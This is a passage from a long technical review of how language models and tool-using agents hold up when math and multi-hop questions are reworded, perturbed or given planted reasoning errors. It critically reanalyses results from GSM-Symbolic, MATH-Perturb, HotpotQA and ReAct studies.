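The last column adjusts for the number of tests. Twenty tests at the 5% level will produce one false positive on average even if there are no real effects. The Holm–Bonferroni correction accounts for this by multiplying the smallest P value by 20, the next by 19 and so on. After the correction, only phi-2, a small Microsoft model from 2023, still showed a significant effect.

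### "Not significant" does not mean "no effect"

The other 19 models may also have been affected. Llama 3 8B Instruct lost 7.1 points, slightly more than Mathstral's 6.9, but only Mathstral's result was significant before correction.

For Gemma 2 27B, the interval runs from 0.14 to 1.81. If the model has a 90% chance of solving a question, that range covers anything from a drop to 56% to a rise to 94%. The study's 100 templates are too few to distinguish between these possibilities, so the result is inconclusive and isn't evidence that the model is robust.

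Accuracy fell for 19 of the 20 models, and the average change across all 20 was a drop of 5.3 points. Such a lopsided result would be extremely unlikely if new names and numbers had no effect and the models were independent. The models aren't independent, because they answered the same questions and many belong to the same families, so the result is weaker evidence, but it still suggests that the variants were somewhat harder for models of this kind. Długosz and colleagues fitted each model separately. A single regression on all 20 would test the average effect directly and would probably be more sensitive.

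Scores for the same model also differ by as much as 27 points between the original study and the reproduction. Długosz and colleagues mention different model versions and small differences in prompts, but some of the gap may come from a copying error. GSM-Symbolic's results table gives the same score on the variants, 25.6%, for Gemma 7B and its instruction-trained version, while in the new runs they scored 47.7% and 22.8%, respectively. The old figure probably belongs to the instruction-trained version, in which case the 24-point drop that the table implies for the base model is not real. The table also gives a single score for both versions of Llama 3 8B.

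### Larger numbers, and letting Python do the arithmetic

If the variants were harder, larger numbers may be one reason. Długosz and colleagues found that the whole numbers in the question texts tended to be larger in the variants. They measured the difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It was 0.12, so for some cut-off, the share of numbers at or below it was 12 percentage points lower in the variants.

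Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that differences in arithmetic difficulty didn't matter. They found only slightly more three-digit answers in the variants. They also checked the calculations that Gemma 2 9B wrote out, and 98.9% were correct on the original questions, compared with 98.3% on the variants. But errors accumulate over a solution, and with four calculations the chance of at least one error would rise from 4.3% to 6.6%. This could explain about 2 points of the 8-point drop that they report for the model.

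To adjust for the size of the numbers, Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each question and included the total in the regression. In the baker's problem the numbers are 3, 12 and 20, so the total is 0.48 + 1.08 + 1.30 = 2.86. With 30 trays and 200 rolls sold, it would be 4.86, because multiplying a number by 10 adds 1 to the total.

After this adjustment, the difference between originals and variants was no longer significant for four of the eight affected models. The adjustment explained more of the difference for some models than for others. Phi-3.5-mini's odds ratio rose substantially, from 0.33 to 0.59. Gemma 2B's rose only from 0.42 to 0.49, which raised its P value from 0.030 to 0.081 but left most of the estimated effect in place.

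The eight models also wrote Python functions to solve the problems, and the effect was clearest for Phi-2. For the baker's problem, a model would store 3, 12 and 20 in named variables and return half of what remains after the morning, and Python would compute the answer, 8.

| Worked examples in the prompt | phi-2, originals | phi-2, variants |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prose | 60.0% | 39.7% |
| Prose with headings for facts, goal and solution | 63.0% | 46.0% |
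| Short Python function | 63.0% | 66.6% |
| Python function with the same headings | 66.0% | 63.8% |

A gap of 20 points disappears when phi-2 writes a program instead of doing the calculations itself. Długosz and colleagues conclude that phi-2 can still largely reason through such problems but makes mistakes in the arithmetic. Arithmetic doesn't explain every error, though. In one variant, someone hires a car from 3 PM to 9 PM with one hour free, pays $13 for the first paid hour and twice that for each later one. The cost is 13 + 4 × 26 = $117. Phi-2 doubled the price again every hour and continued past the fortieth hour. Writing a program may have helped partly by making it less likely to keep generating text like this.

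For five of the eight models, the effect was not significant with any of the four alternative prompts. This doesn't always indicate robustness, because a model that already fails most of the original questions has little room to do worse on the variants. With the two alternative prose prompts, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the originals fell from 55% to 21% and 16%, often because it returned nothing.

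Długosz and colleagues argue that arithmetic slips shouldn't count as reasoning errors. The distinction is useful, but large numbers can also lead a model to choose the wrong steps. In *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Shrestha, Kim and Ross created GSM-Ranges, a set of GSM8K questions rewritten with numbers of very different sizes, and graded logical errors separately from other errors. Models made considerably more logical errors as the numbers grew. Models that could do a calculation on its own also did worse when the same kind of calculation was part of a word problem. Running the calculations in Python would correct the arithmetic but not the logical errors. Most of the models tested were small, so larger ones may have less difficulty.

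The re-evaluation covers no proprietary models, none with more than 27 billion parameters and none newer than those in the original study. It also doesn't test the longer problems or the irrelevant clauses, so the largest drops in GSM-Symbolic remain unchallenged.

### Newer models and irrelevant sentences

Later work suggests that larger models handle changes that keep the meaning well. *GSM-Identity* (Negi, Puccetti and Esuli, 2026) made questions more complicated while preserving their meaning, and compared models with people. Models with about seven billion parameters did roughly as well as the people, while those with more than 70 billion were more accurate and less affected by the changes. People were also sensitive to the changes, so it is hard to argue that any sensitivity to rewording rules out reasoning. GPT-4.1's low mismatch rate on Faghih and colleagues' GSM8K paraphrases is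 further evidence that stronger models handle such changes well.

Changes that alter the problem still cause large drops in performance. Singh and colleagues tested 14 models on questions whose content they had changed, and report declines throughout. The declines were larger when they combined these changes with those from GSM-Symbolic or GSM-Plus, and the average drop rate reached 28% in their strictest setting. Some of the decline may be because the changed questions were harder, since they were not meant to be equivalent to the originals.

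Sensitivity to irrelevant information still seems the weakness most likely to last. *BanglaMATH* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, the two strongest models in the study, on Bangla problems for grades 6 to 8. Both lost about 20% accuracy when the researchers added two irrelevant details, and both changed their solutions to use those details, the same error as in the kiwi problem. But the problems were harder than GSM8K's, and every model in the study scored below 50% on those with four or more steps. A model that already gets many problems wrong would be easier to distract, so a strong model might lose much less accuracy on simple English problems.

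How researchers write the irrelevant sentences also matters, and some have become more careful. *DAGGER* (2026) had a language model propose only the extra sentences and where to put them, so the original text stayed unchanged. The problems come from two existing Bangla datasets, and the added sentences mention people and quantities from the same story, which makes them hard to filter out by topic. After two rounds of checks, 3,685 altered problems remained.

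*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) describes a new version of GSM-NoOp. Claude Opus 4.7 suggested three clauses for each template, and the researchers picked one by hand that was plausible but had no effect on the calculation. This should exclude clauses that change the answer, but it may not exclude ones like the shopper's inflation rate, which a reader could easily think they were meant to use. The simplest check would be to give people the same questions. If they also took off the 10%, the clause would be a poor test of reasoning, but if they ignored it, the models' errors would be much harder to blame on the question.

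## Competition mathematics: harder variants and how changes spread through long solutions

In most altered GSM8K questions, the steps that solved the original still work. Competition problems allow a different test because a small edit can make the usual method fail. Their solutions are also longer, so a change in the question can affect more steps before the answer.

### Simple and hard variants of one problem

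For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had twelve doctoral students with strong mathematical backgrounds edit 279 problems from MATH's highest difficulty level. For each problem, the students wrote a simple variant that the original method still solves and a hard variant that it doesn't. They changed as little text as possible and made sure that each variant's answer differed from the original answer.

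In one of the original problems, three of ten people sitting around a table are picked at random to give a presentation, and the task is to find the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. Of the 120 ways to pick three people, ten give consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three present in a particular order, and the task is to find the probability that the first presenter sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must then sit in the middle of the three, which is true of a third of the possible orders, so the answer falls to 1/36.

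Most simple variants have new numbers, and some ask for a related quantity. For the hard variants, the editors made changes such as raising the degree of a polynomial, making a number too large for a solver to try every case, or removing a symmetry that the original solution depended on.

In wording, the hard variants are almost as close to the originals as the simple ones are. Huang and colleagues used each variant's embedding to search for its original among all 279, and scored the search by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right problem always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The simple variants scored 0.995 and the hard ones 0.986. As with "20" and "2" in the baker's problem, similar wording is a poor guide to whether two problems have the same solution.

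A second editor checked every answer, and the team rechecked every problem where o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, gave a different answer. Errors that o1-mini shared could have survived these checks, but such errors are probably rare.

### How far accuracy fell

The 18 models reasoned in text, without worked examples or tools. Huang and colleagues ruled out tools because a short program could solve many of the problems by brute force. They graded answers with algebra software that accepts equivalent expressions, so strict scoring is unlikely to explain much of the results below. The table shows results for seven of the models.

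| Model | Originals | Simple variants | Hard variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 58.8% | 51.6% | 27.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.1% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

Averaged over all 18 models, accuracy fell by 2.5 points on the simple variants and by 20 points on the hard ones. The drops on the hard variants ranged from 5 to 32 points. (The paper's abstract gives 16.5 points for o1-mini and 12.9 for Gemini, but those figures compare the hard variants with the simple ones. Measured from the originals, the drops are 15.8 and 14.3.)

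Most of the drops on the simple variants are too small to interpret. GPT-4o lost 5 points, only a little more than one standard error for 279 problems if the two scores are independent. A paired test would be more sensitive, but of the 18 models only MetaMath-13B shows a drop clearly larger than chance.

MetaMath's score also fell, evidently because it had learned particular training problems. Huang and colleagues took 164 of their problems from MATH's training set and 115 from its test set. MetaMath solved 32.3% of the original training problems but only 5.2% of the original test problems. New numbers were enough to remove this advantage, as it solved 7.3% of the simple variants of the training problems and 7.8% of those of the test problems. o1-mini did about equally well on both sets of originals, solving 93.9% and 94.8%.

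Functional MATH, an earlier set of MATH problems with new numbers, produced much larger relative drops of 58% to 80% in 2024, when the best model tested was GPT-4. Huang and colleagues found no drops that large and interpret this as a sign of progress. The models they tested are now dated too, since none is newer than December 2024, so the size of the drop on hard variants is weak evidence about current systems.

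### A harder problem or the wrong method?

The editors intended the hard variants to be more difficult, so any solver should do worse on them. A student who can factor a quadratic may fail on a polynomial of degree six without having confused the two. The drop alone therefore doesn't show that models stick to a remembered method.

Reading the failed solutions gives better evidence. Huang and colleagues examined 20 errors by each model on hard problems where it had solved an easier version. They estimated that memorised methods or conditions caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. These figures are rough because the samples are small, and o1-mini's true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

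Even so, they allow an estimate of how much this habit matters. o1-mini failed 56 hard variants after solving an easier version. If a remembered method caused 40% of those failures, it accounts for about 22 problems, or 8 of the 15.8 points the model lost. The remaining loss would come from the variants simply being harder.

On the seating problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the presenters had a particular order. It then correctly wrote that all three must be sitting consecutively, but gave the original problem's answer of 1/12. It solved the problem in 10 of 20 repeated attempts, and three of the ten failures took this form.

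o1-mini made a milder mistake. The original problem asks for all integers *n* for which ⌊*n*²/4⌋ − ⌊*n*/2⌋² = 2, where the brackets mean rounding down. The hard variant replaces the 4 with 9 and the 2 under *n* with 3, and asks only for the smallest such integer. The answer is 10. o1-mini found both 10 and 13 and gave both, as the original wording would have required. It did this in a quarter of 20 attempts and was right in the others. The new mathematics gave it no trouble here, and it failed only because it answered the old request.

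On hard variants, 9 of o1-mini's 60 wrong answers and 10 of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's 61 exactly matched the original problem's answer. For most of the other models, the share was below 10%. The models rarely repeated a memorised solution word for word, and Huang and colleagues found only one pair of identical responses. In most cases, the model worked through the problem afresh but lost track of the new condition while solving it.

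### Too little sensitivity

A model that answers 1/12 to both versions of the seating problem keeps its answer when it should change it, which is the opposite of being fragile under rewording. The two faults also need opposite remedies. Training a model to give the same answer to every paraphrase might reduce fragility but make it more likely to miss changes that matter, if the model learned to disregard small edits in general. Huang and colleagues have a similar worry about fine-tuning on a narrow range of problems.

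Hard variants change the right answer, so they should be scored by accuracy, ideally with a control for difficulty. The control could be a set of new problems that are as hard as the variants but don't resemble anything in MATH. If models did better on the new problems, the variants' resemblance to MATH problems would be lowering accuracy.

In a different experiment, Huang and colleagues put the original problem and its solution in the prompt as a worked example. This raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the simple variants from 58.4% to 83.2%, as expected, since the original method still works on them. Its accuracy on the hard variants rose from 38.7% to 49.5%. It newly solved 57 of them and newly failed 27. For o1-mini, both numbers were 24, so its accuracy on the hard variants stayed the same.

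They attribute the new failures to the worked example, which can lead a model to apply the old solution. That probably happened in some cases, but without a repeat-run baseline, ordinary variation between runs may account for others. The original problem was also nearly always a more useful example than a random problem from the same subject, so on average, seeing the old method helped more than it misled. GPT-4o solved 43.0% of the hard variants with the original in the prompt and 37.3% with a random problem.

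### Reversed problems

*REVERSEMATH* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a program to reverse problems automatically, one of the changes in GSM-Plus. The program hides one number in a problem, adds the original answer as a fact, and asks for the hidden number. For the circle inside an equilateral triangle, the reversed problem would give the area outside the circle, 3√3 − π, and ask for the radius, which is 1. Gemini 3 Flash rewrote each reversed problem in natural language and then solved it, and the program kept only the problems where Gemini found the hidden number.

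Of 20 open models tested on 500 MATH problems, 12 scored higher on the reversed versions than on the originals, 7 scored lower and one scored the same. The largest gain was 5.2 points and the largest loss 6.6. Most models solved some problems only in the original form and others only in the reversed form, which the averages again don't show. Models from the same family tended to fail on the same reversed problems, which suggests that shared training has some influence.

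These results are weak evidence about robustness. The filter removed any reversed problem that Gemini couldn't solve, which probably made the set easier. The hidden number is also often a small integer, and a model can guess a radius of 1 more easily than 3√3 − π. Some of the scores also look too low. Qwen3-8B got 68.7% on the originals, but Faghih and colleagues measured it at 81% on their MATH sample without extended reasoning and 100% with it. Qwen3-32B did worse than Qwen3-4B. Truncated or misread answers could explain these scores, and if so, they may also have affected the comparison.

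### A bound on how far a change can travel

These studies compare the question with the answer and leave out what happens between them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, tried to describe that part mathematically. They represent the question as a vector *x* and the state of the reasoning after step *k* as another vector, *h*ₖ. Each step computes a new state from the previous one and the question:

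*h*ₖ = *f*(*h*ₖ₋₁, *x*)

Their main assumption is that *f* is Lipschitz continuous. In plain words, there is a limit to how much the output can change for a given change in the input, so a tiny change can never cause a sudden jump. For any two states and any two questions,

‖*f*(*h*, *x*) − *f*(*h*′, *x*′)‖ ≤ *γ*‖*h* − *h*′‖ + *C*‖*x* − *x*′‖

where the double bars mean length. The constant *γ* limits how much of a difference in the reasoning survives a step. The constant *C* limits how much difference the altered question adds at each step. Wang and colleagues assume that *γ* is below 1, so that differences already in the reasoning shrink.

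Let *δ* be the change in the question and *ε*ₖ the resulting difference in the reasoning after step *k*. Applying the assumption once per step gives ‖*ε*ₖ‖ ≤ *γ*‖*ε*ₖ₋₁‖ + *C*‖*δ*‖. Over *K* steps this adds up to the paper's bound,

‖*ε*_K‖ ≤ (*Aγ*ᴷ + *C*(1 − *γ*ᴷ)/(1 − *γ*))‖*δ*‖

where *A* is the largest difference after the first step, relative to the size of the change. As *K* grows, *γ*ᴷ approaches zero and the right-hand side approaches *C*‖*δ*‖/(1 − *γ*). This limit isn't zero, because the altered question stays in the context and affects every step anew. If the final answer can tolerate a difference of up to *R*, then even endless reasoning can guarantee the same answer only when ‖*δ*‖ is at most *R*(1 − *γ*)/*C*.

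Suppose, for example, that *γ* is 0.5, *C* is 1 and the question changes by 0.1. Both runs start from the same blank state, so after one step they differ by at most 0.1. The bound rises to 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15 after two steps and 0.175 after three, and levels off at 0.2. If instead the question is unchanged but the reasoning begins with an error of size 1, that error shrinks to at most 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, and approaches zero.

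Wang and colleagues conclude that more steps dampen the effect of an altered question without removing it. The mathematics supports the claim that the effect remains, in the sense that the guaranteed limit never reaches zero, but not the claim that more steps dampen it. By the Lipschitz assumption, *A* can't be larger than *C*, so the bound rises with the number of steps, as in the example with 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175. Only a difference that was in the reasoning from the start fades. The claim that longer reasoning protects against a changed question therefore has to rest on experiments.

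They also worked out the bound for linear self-attention. Attention is the operation by which a language model weighs each token against the others, and the linear version leaves out a step that makes the usual one hard to analyse. With endless reasoning, the largest tolerable change is

(1 − *γ*)*R* / (*η* + *τH*²), where *γ* = √(*η*² + 4*τ*²*X*²*H*²)

Here *X* and *H* are the maximum lengths of the question vector and the reasoning vector, *η* is the share of each vector that passes through a step unchanged, and *τ* depends on the training data. If *X* or *H* grows, *γ* rises and the tolerable change shrinks, so longer vectors make a model less robust. Wang and colleagues also claim that more varied training data makes a model more sensitive, but they didn't test this, and the formula seems to imply the opposite, since *τ* falls as the variance of the data rises.

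### The tests on MATH

Wang and colleagues kept each question the same and changed the instructions around it, using 13 to 29 prompts per model on 500 MATH problems. Neither these prompts nor Hua and colleagues' templates, which barely changed average accuracy on MATH, test the effect of rewording the question.

They measured output fluctuation with entropy. If a share *p*ᵢ of a model's *M* answers to a question are the string *i*, the fluctuation is

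−Σ*p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ / log₂ *M*

which is 0 when all the answers are the same and 1 when they all differ. If one prompt out of 13 gives a different answer from the rest, the value is 0.106. The formula compares strings, so two forms of the same answer would count as different unless something had standardised them first.

| Model | Average accuracy | Output fluctuation | Estimated *γ* |
|---|---|---|---|
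| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% | 0.475 | 0.662 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.8% | 0.366 | 0.476 |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 64.8% | 0.158 | 0.879 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77.2% | 0.097 | 0.754 |

More accurate models gave steadier answers, and fluctuation tended to fall as solutions got longer. When Wang and colleagues told the models to use a set number of steps, from 1 to 16, fluctuation fell at first and then levelled off, as the team had predicted. But the curves combine four models and three datasets. If the more accurate models also wrote longer solutions, the same curve would appear even if extra steps didn't make any single model's answers steadier.

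The predictions about vector length have weaker support. Across all models and datasets, the length of the question vector had a correlation of 0.506 with fluctuation, and the length of the reasoning vector had a correlation of 0.229. On MATH alone, the correlation for the question vector was 0.415. Typical vector lengths differ from model to model, so part of the correlation may only reflect differences between stable and unstable models. Wang and colleagues also used their theory to choose the prompt with the shortest vectors for each question. Compared with the standard prompt, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MATH from 46.8% to 47.2% and Qwen3 8B's from 77.4% to 77.6%, which is two more correct answers out of 500 for Llama and one more for Qwen.

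### What the bound doesn't predict

The bound is a worst case under its assumptions, and real models may stay far below it. It also can't be used to rank models. In the table, the two models trained to reason at length have the highest *γ*, which should mean the weakest damping per step, yet their answers fluctuate least. Differences in *C* or *R* could offset the higher *γ*, but the theory doesn't predict those values. The estimates of *γ* are also unreliable, because Wang and colleagues obtained them by treating the upper bound as the exact value.

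Lipschitz continuity is a doubtful assumption for a model that writes text. The model has to choose particular tokens as it goes, and when two are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one it picks and, with it, the rest of the solution. The assumption rules out such sudden jumps. A very large *C* or *γ* might accommodate them, but then the bound would allow almost any change in the answer.

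The bound also doesn't account for meaning. The hard variants in *MATH-Perturb* are very close to their originals, yet a good solver's reasoning should change substantially. Because the theory treats every change in reasoning as error, it can't be used to determine whether a particular change to the question should matter.

### Errors planted in the reasoning

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) directly tested how reasoning affects the answer by altering the reasoning and leaving the question unchanged. They gave 13 models the beginning of a written solution to a GSM8K problem and asked them to finish it, once with the correct text and once with an altered version. They used 100 problems for each of five kinds of alteration.

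In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons and a friend gives him 42 more. The altered solution contains the error 42 + 14 = 54. GPT-4o mini halved the 54, as the next step required, and answered 27 instead of 28. Given a similar error in another problem, Gemini 3 Flash recalculated the amount, described the error as a typo, and got the right answer.

The other alterations changed a unit, added a false claim about what the problem's author thinks, left out steps, or inserted irrelevant remarks. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell with each alteration, so a minus sign means it rose.

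| Model | Wrong arithmetic | Changed unit | False claim | Missing steps | Extra remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 58 | 33 | 7 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56 | 11 | 7 | 0 | −2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 | 7 | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 25 | 20 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 3 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Wrong arithmetic did by far the most damage to small models and very little to most large ones, so hardly any of the 13 models had a loss close to the 18-point average. With 100 problems per cell, differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

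Two of the columns need some care. Many GSM8K questions ask how long something takes without naming a unit, so a model that continued in seconds could be correct and still be marked wrong, as Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal mention. The extra remarks may also have made some problems too easy. In a problem about Rachel's age, the added text gives her age this year as 19, which is the answer.

A false claim could also affect more than the number it referred to. In one question, someone did 30 squats yesterday and plans to increase the number each day "by 5 more than the previous day". With the clean text, Ministral 8B answered 45. With an added remark that the author thinks 40 + 5 = 4, it treated the daily increase itself as growing by five and answered 60. The wording allows that reading, though it isn't the intended one. The remark seems to have changed how the model interpreted the ambiguous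 sentence.

### When models recover

An ICLR 2026 study tested seven interventions in the reasoning of models trained to reason at length. The models mostly recovered, though less well when the intervention came early.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The heavy losses in *Fragile Thoughts* come from small models that weren't built for long reasoning, while most of its large models lost 8 points or less even to wrong arithmetic. The task also matters, because a GSM8K solution has only a few steps and the models were told to complete one that someone else had begun. A model that takes the given text as correct may have only one calculation left and little occasion to check anything, whereas a model that reasons at length has room to go back to the question and work the problem out again.

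The weaker recovery from early changes doesn't fit the theory well. If differences in the reasoning shrink at every step, an early error should do the least harm, because it has the most steps in which to fade. But a written error stays in the context instead of fading as the vectors do, so the model can use it at every later step, much as it uses the question. Other evidence on timing is mixed. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal cite one study in which early errors grew through the later steps, and another in which errors near the end did the most harm. More of the solution builds on an early error, but the model has fewer steps left to correct a late one, so which does more harm may well depend on how much the model checks its work.

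If rewording a question caused one arithmetic slip in 10% of solutions, Gemma 3 4B would lose about 6% of its correct answers, because it kept only 41% of its accuracy when the given solution contained such a slip. Qwen3 235B kept 97% and would lose about 0.3%. Large models may also make fewer slips, but catching more of them may partly explain why they do so much better on paraphrased questions.

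The estimate is probably too optimistic for changes that affect how a model reads the question. Any model that redoes the sum will find a planted error such as 42 + 14 = 54. But when Claude 3.5 Sonnet mistook the seating problem for the more familiar one, every calculation after that was correct, so checking the arithmetic wouldn't have revealed the mistake. Only rereading the exact wording of the question could have.

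### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Work from 2025 found that altering a question can make a model's reasoning wrong without changing its final answer, so answer consistency understates how much has changed. In the baker's problem, for example, the baker sells half of the last 16 rolls and keeps the other half, so a model that misreads the question and reports the afternoon's sales still gives the correct answer, 8. A study that compares only answers would count that model as correct and consistent, which is a reason to compare trajectories as well, as *AgentDiff* does.

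## Multi-hop questions and tool use: HotpotQA and ReAct agents

On HotpotQA, rewording a question can affect a ReAct agent's searches as well as its reasoning, because many of its search terms come from the question.

### One question, two searches

In the invented example that asks where the author of *The Salt Ledger* was born, the agent went from the novel's article to the one about Ines Varga and answered "Trieste".

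A variant might ask, "In which city was the novelist who wrote *The Salt Ledger* born?" The meaning is the same, but the agent may take different words from the question.

1. The agent searches for "novelist The Salt Ledger". The tool matches keywords, and its first result is an article about Pavel Orn, a novelist who turned the book into a play.
2. The agent opens that article, takes Orn for the author and reads that he was born in Graz.
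3. It answers "Graz".

The agent can still correct the error at step 2. If the article mentions that Orn adapted "Ines Varga's novel", the agent can search for Varga next and answer "Trieste". A study that compared only the answers would then find no effect, although the agent had read different texts and made an extra search. If the article doesn't mention Varga, the agent has little reason to search again.

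A chain-of-thought agent given ten paragraphs might also confuse the two writers, but the wording of the question wouldn't affect whether Orn's article was among the ten.

### How much of the change comes from the search

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* measured the two effects separately, in a system that searches Wikipedia once and then answers. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B five paraphrases of each HotpotQA question. In one condition, the system searched for five passages separately for each paraphrase. In the other, it used the passages found for the original question with every paraphrase.

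The passages for two paraphrases had an average Jaccard overlap of 46%. Two lists of five that share three passages have an overlap of 3/7, or 43%, so a typical pair of paraphrases had about three passages in common.

According to an LLM judge, average agreement between the answers was 62.5% with separate searches and 71.9% with the same passages. Using the same passages reduced disagreement from 37.5% to 28.1%, so about a quarter of it came from the search. Semantic drift in the paraphrases may explain some of the remaining disagreement.

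Different passages don't always lead to different answers. On TriviaQA, the overlap between passages was only 32.5%, yet agreement between answers was 77.8% with separate searches, perhaps because many Wikipedia passages contain the same well-known fact. On MuSiQue, another multi-hop benchmark, using the same passages raised agreement from 48.2% to 69.7%, more than twice the improvement on HotpotQA. The search may matter more when fewer passages contain the necessary facts.

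Chain-of-thought prompting didn't make the model's HotpotQA answers more consistent. Agreement with separate searches was 59.6% with it and 62.5% without it.

A ReAct agent can search again after a bad search, which may correct the mistake or add another. Its sensitivity to wording could therefore be lower or higher than these figures for systems that search only once.

### Training a system to give the same answer

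The researchers then trained the model to answer paraphrases alike. For each training question, it received six paraphrases with their own search results and wrote four answers to each, 24 in all. Let *o*ᵢⱼ be answer *j* to paraphrase *i*. Its consistency reward is

*r*ᵢⱼ = average of sim(*o*ᵢⱼ, *o*ᵤₘ) over all answers *m* to the other paraphrases *u* ≠ *i*

where sim is BLEU-1, a score based on how many words two texts share. If most answers to the other paraphrases are "Trieste", then "Trieste" earns a higher reward than "Graz". The same would happen if most of them were wrong, so the researchers added an equally weighted reward for overlap with the reference answer. Training then made the answers with above-average rewards for their paraphrase more likely. To save computation, the program compared each answer with three others instead of all 20.

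The table gives the HotpotQA results for Llama 3.1 8B. Ordinary fine-tuning means training on the paraphrases paired with their correct answers.

| Method | Exact match | Output contains the answer | Agreement, separate searches | Agreement, same passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 37.0% | 42.0% | 62.5% | 71.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 39.7% | 47.2% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Consistency training | 45.0% | 48.0% | 73.6% | 88.2% |

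When the agent searched separately for each paraphrase, consistency training raised agreement by 11 points, of which ordinary fine-tuning contributed 8 and the special reward only 3. The reward helped more when the agent had the same passages for every paraphrase. The researchers trained only the model, not the search tool, and search accounted for more than half of the disagreement that remained after training (14.6 of 26.4 points).

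The gain in accuracy is less certain. Nearly all the accuracy figures for the four short-answer benchmarks are whole percentages, as they would be with 100 test questions each. With that many questions, each score would have a standard error of about 5 points, so the 8-point gain in exact matches could be partly chance. But accuracy rose on all four benchmarks, which makes a real improvement likely.

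The agreement scores also can't show whether the trained model had become more likely to miss small edits that do change the answer, like those in *MATH-Perturb*.

### What mattered in early ReAct prompts

The worked examples in early ReAct prompts could affect an agent as much as the question did. *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), the published version of the 2024 brittleness study, examined which parts of the prompt produced ReAct's results. It tested ReAct on AlfWorld, the household text game, and WebShop, a simulated online shop, but not on HotpotQA.

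A standard prompt for AlfWorld showed two solved tasks of the same type as the new one, with thoughts written between the actions. Bhambri and colleagues changed the position of the thoughts, their content, and the choice of examples. The table shows the share of AlfWorld tasks that each model completed.

| Change to the examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Claude Opus |
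|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard ReAct) | 27.6% | 50.7% | 26.7% | 56.6% |
| Thoughts removed | 34.3% | 44.0% | 70.0% | 43.3% |
| All thoughts placed at the start | 46.6% | 61.9% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Thoughts replaced with filler | 30.0% | 41.0% | 36.6% | 30.0% |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6% | 47.6% | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| Both examples from another type of task | 1.6% | 5.2% | 3.3% | 6.6% |

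The filler was advice such as to take a deep breath and work step by step. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that ReAct's performance is explained by the similarity between the examples and the new task, not by the interleaving of thoughts and actions or the content of the thoughts. The last row strongly supports the claim about similarity, because every model failed almost every task. The claim about content is too general, because Claude Opus lost almost half its successes when filler replaced the thoughts, a larger drop than chance would usually produce even with only 60 tasks.

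The synonym results vary a good deal by model. The examples in the prompt used synonyms for 36 names, such as "aerosolbottle" for "spraybottle", while the new task and the game kept the original names. A model that copied a synonym from the examples would have issued a command the game didn't recognise, which may explain some of the failures.

ReAct completed between 1% and 7% of the WebShop tasks, compared with 40% in the original ReAct paper. With so few successes, it is hard to see whether any change lowered performance.

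Paraphrasing a HotpotQA question might also make it less similar to the examples, but it would still be a two-hop question. That is a much smaller change than asking an agent to heat food when its examples only show how to move objects. Newer models can learn to call tools during training and may need no worked examples, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

### Chain-of-thought against an agent with tools

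Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, compared the two approaches on 500 GSM8K questions and 357 HotpotQA questions. They tested GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B on one clean and four noisy versions of each question. GPT-4o mini wrote extra sentences, which a program placed around the evidence without changing the question or the original sentences. The additions to the baker's problem might look like this.

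- **Background:** "Many bakeries sell out before noon."
- **Similar story:** "In another town, Marta sold rolls at a school fair."
- **Hedged claim:** "The baker reportedly had a busy day."
- **Restated evidence:** "The morning's sales came to 20 rolls."

Only the restatements could contain numbers, and those had to match the original.

The agent had a calculator on GSM8K, and on HotpotQA it could also search and read the evidence sentences and compare values. It used function calling, in which the model writes a structured request and a program runs it, and it usually made only one or two calls per question. In ReAct, by contrast, the model writes a thought before each action. In the mathematics prompts, Zhang and colleagues asked the chain-of-thought model to work step by step before answering, but asked the agent to explain its answer briefly afterward. The agent may therefore have done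 worse partly because it reasoned less in writing.

| Benchmark and model | CoT, clean | CoT, noisy | Agent, clean | Agent, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GPT-4.1 mini | 93.2% | 90.1% | 75.4% | 76.9% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 91.0% | 84.1% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 90.8% | 77.6% | 75.3% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1 mini | 88.0% | 86.8% | 87.1% | 86.3% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 74.6% | 74.5% | 71.8% |
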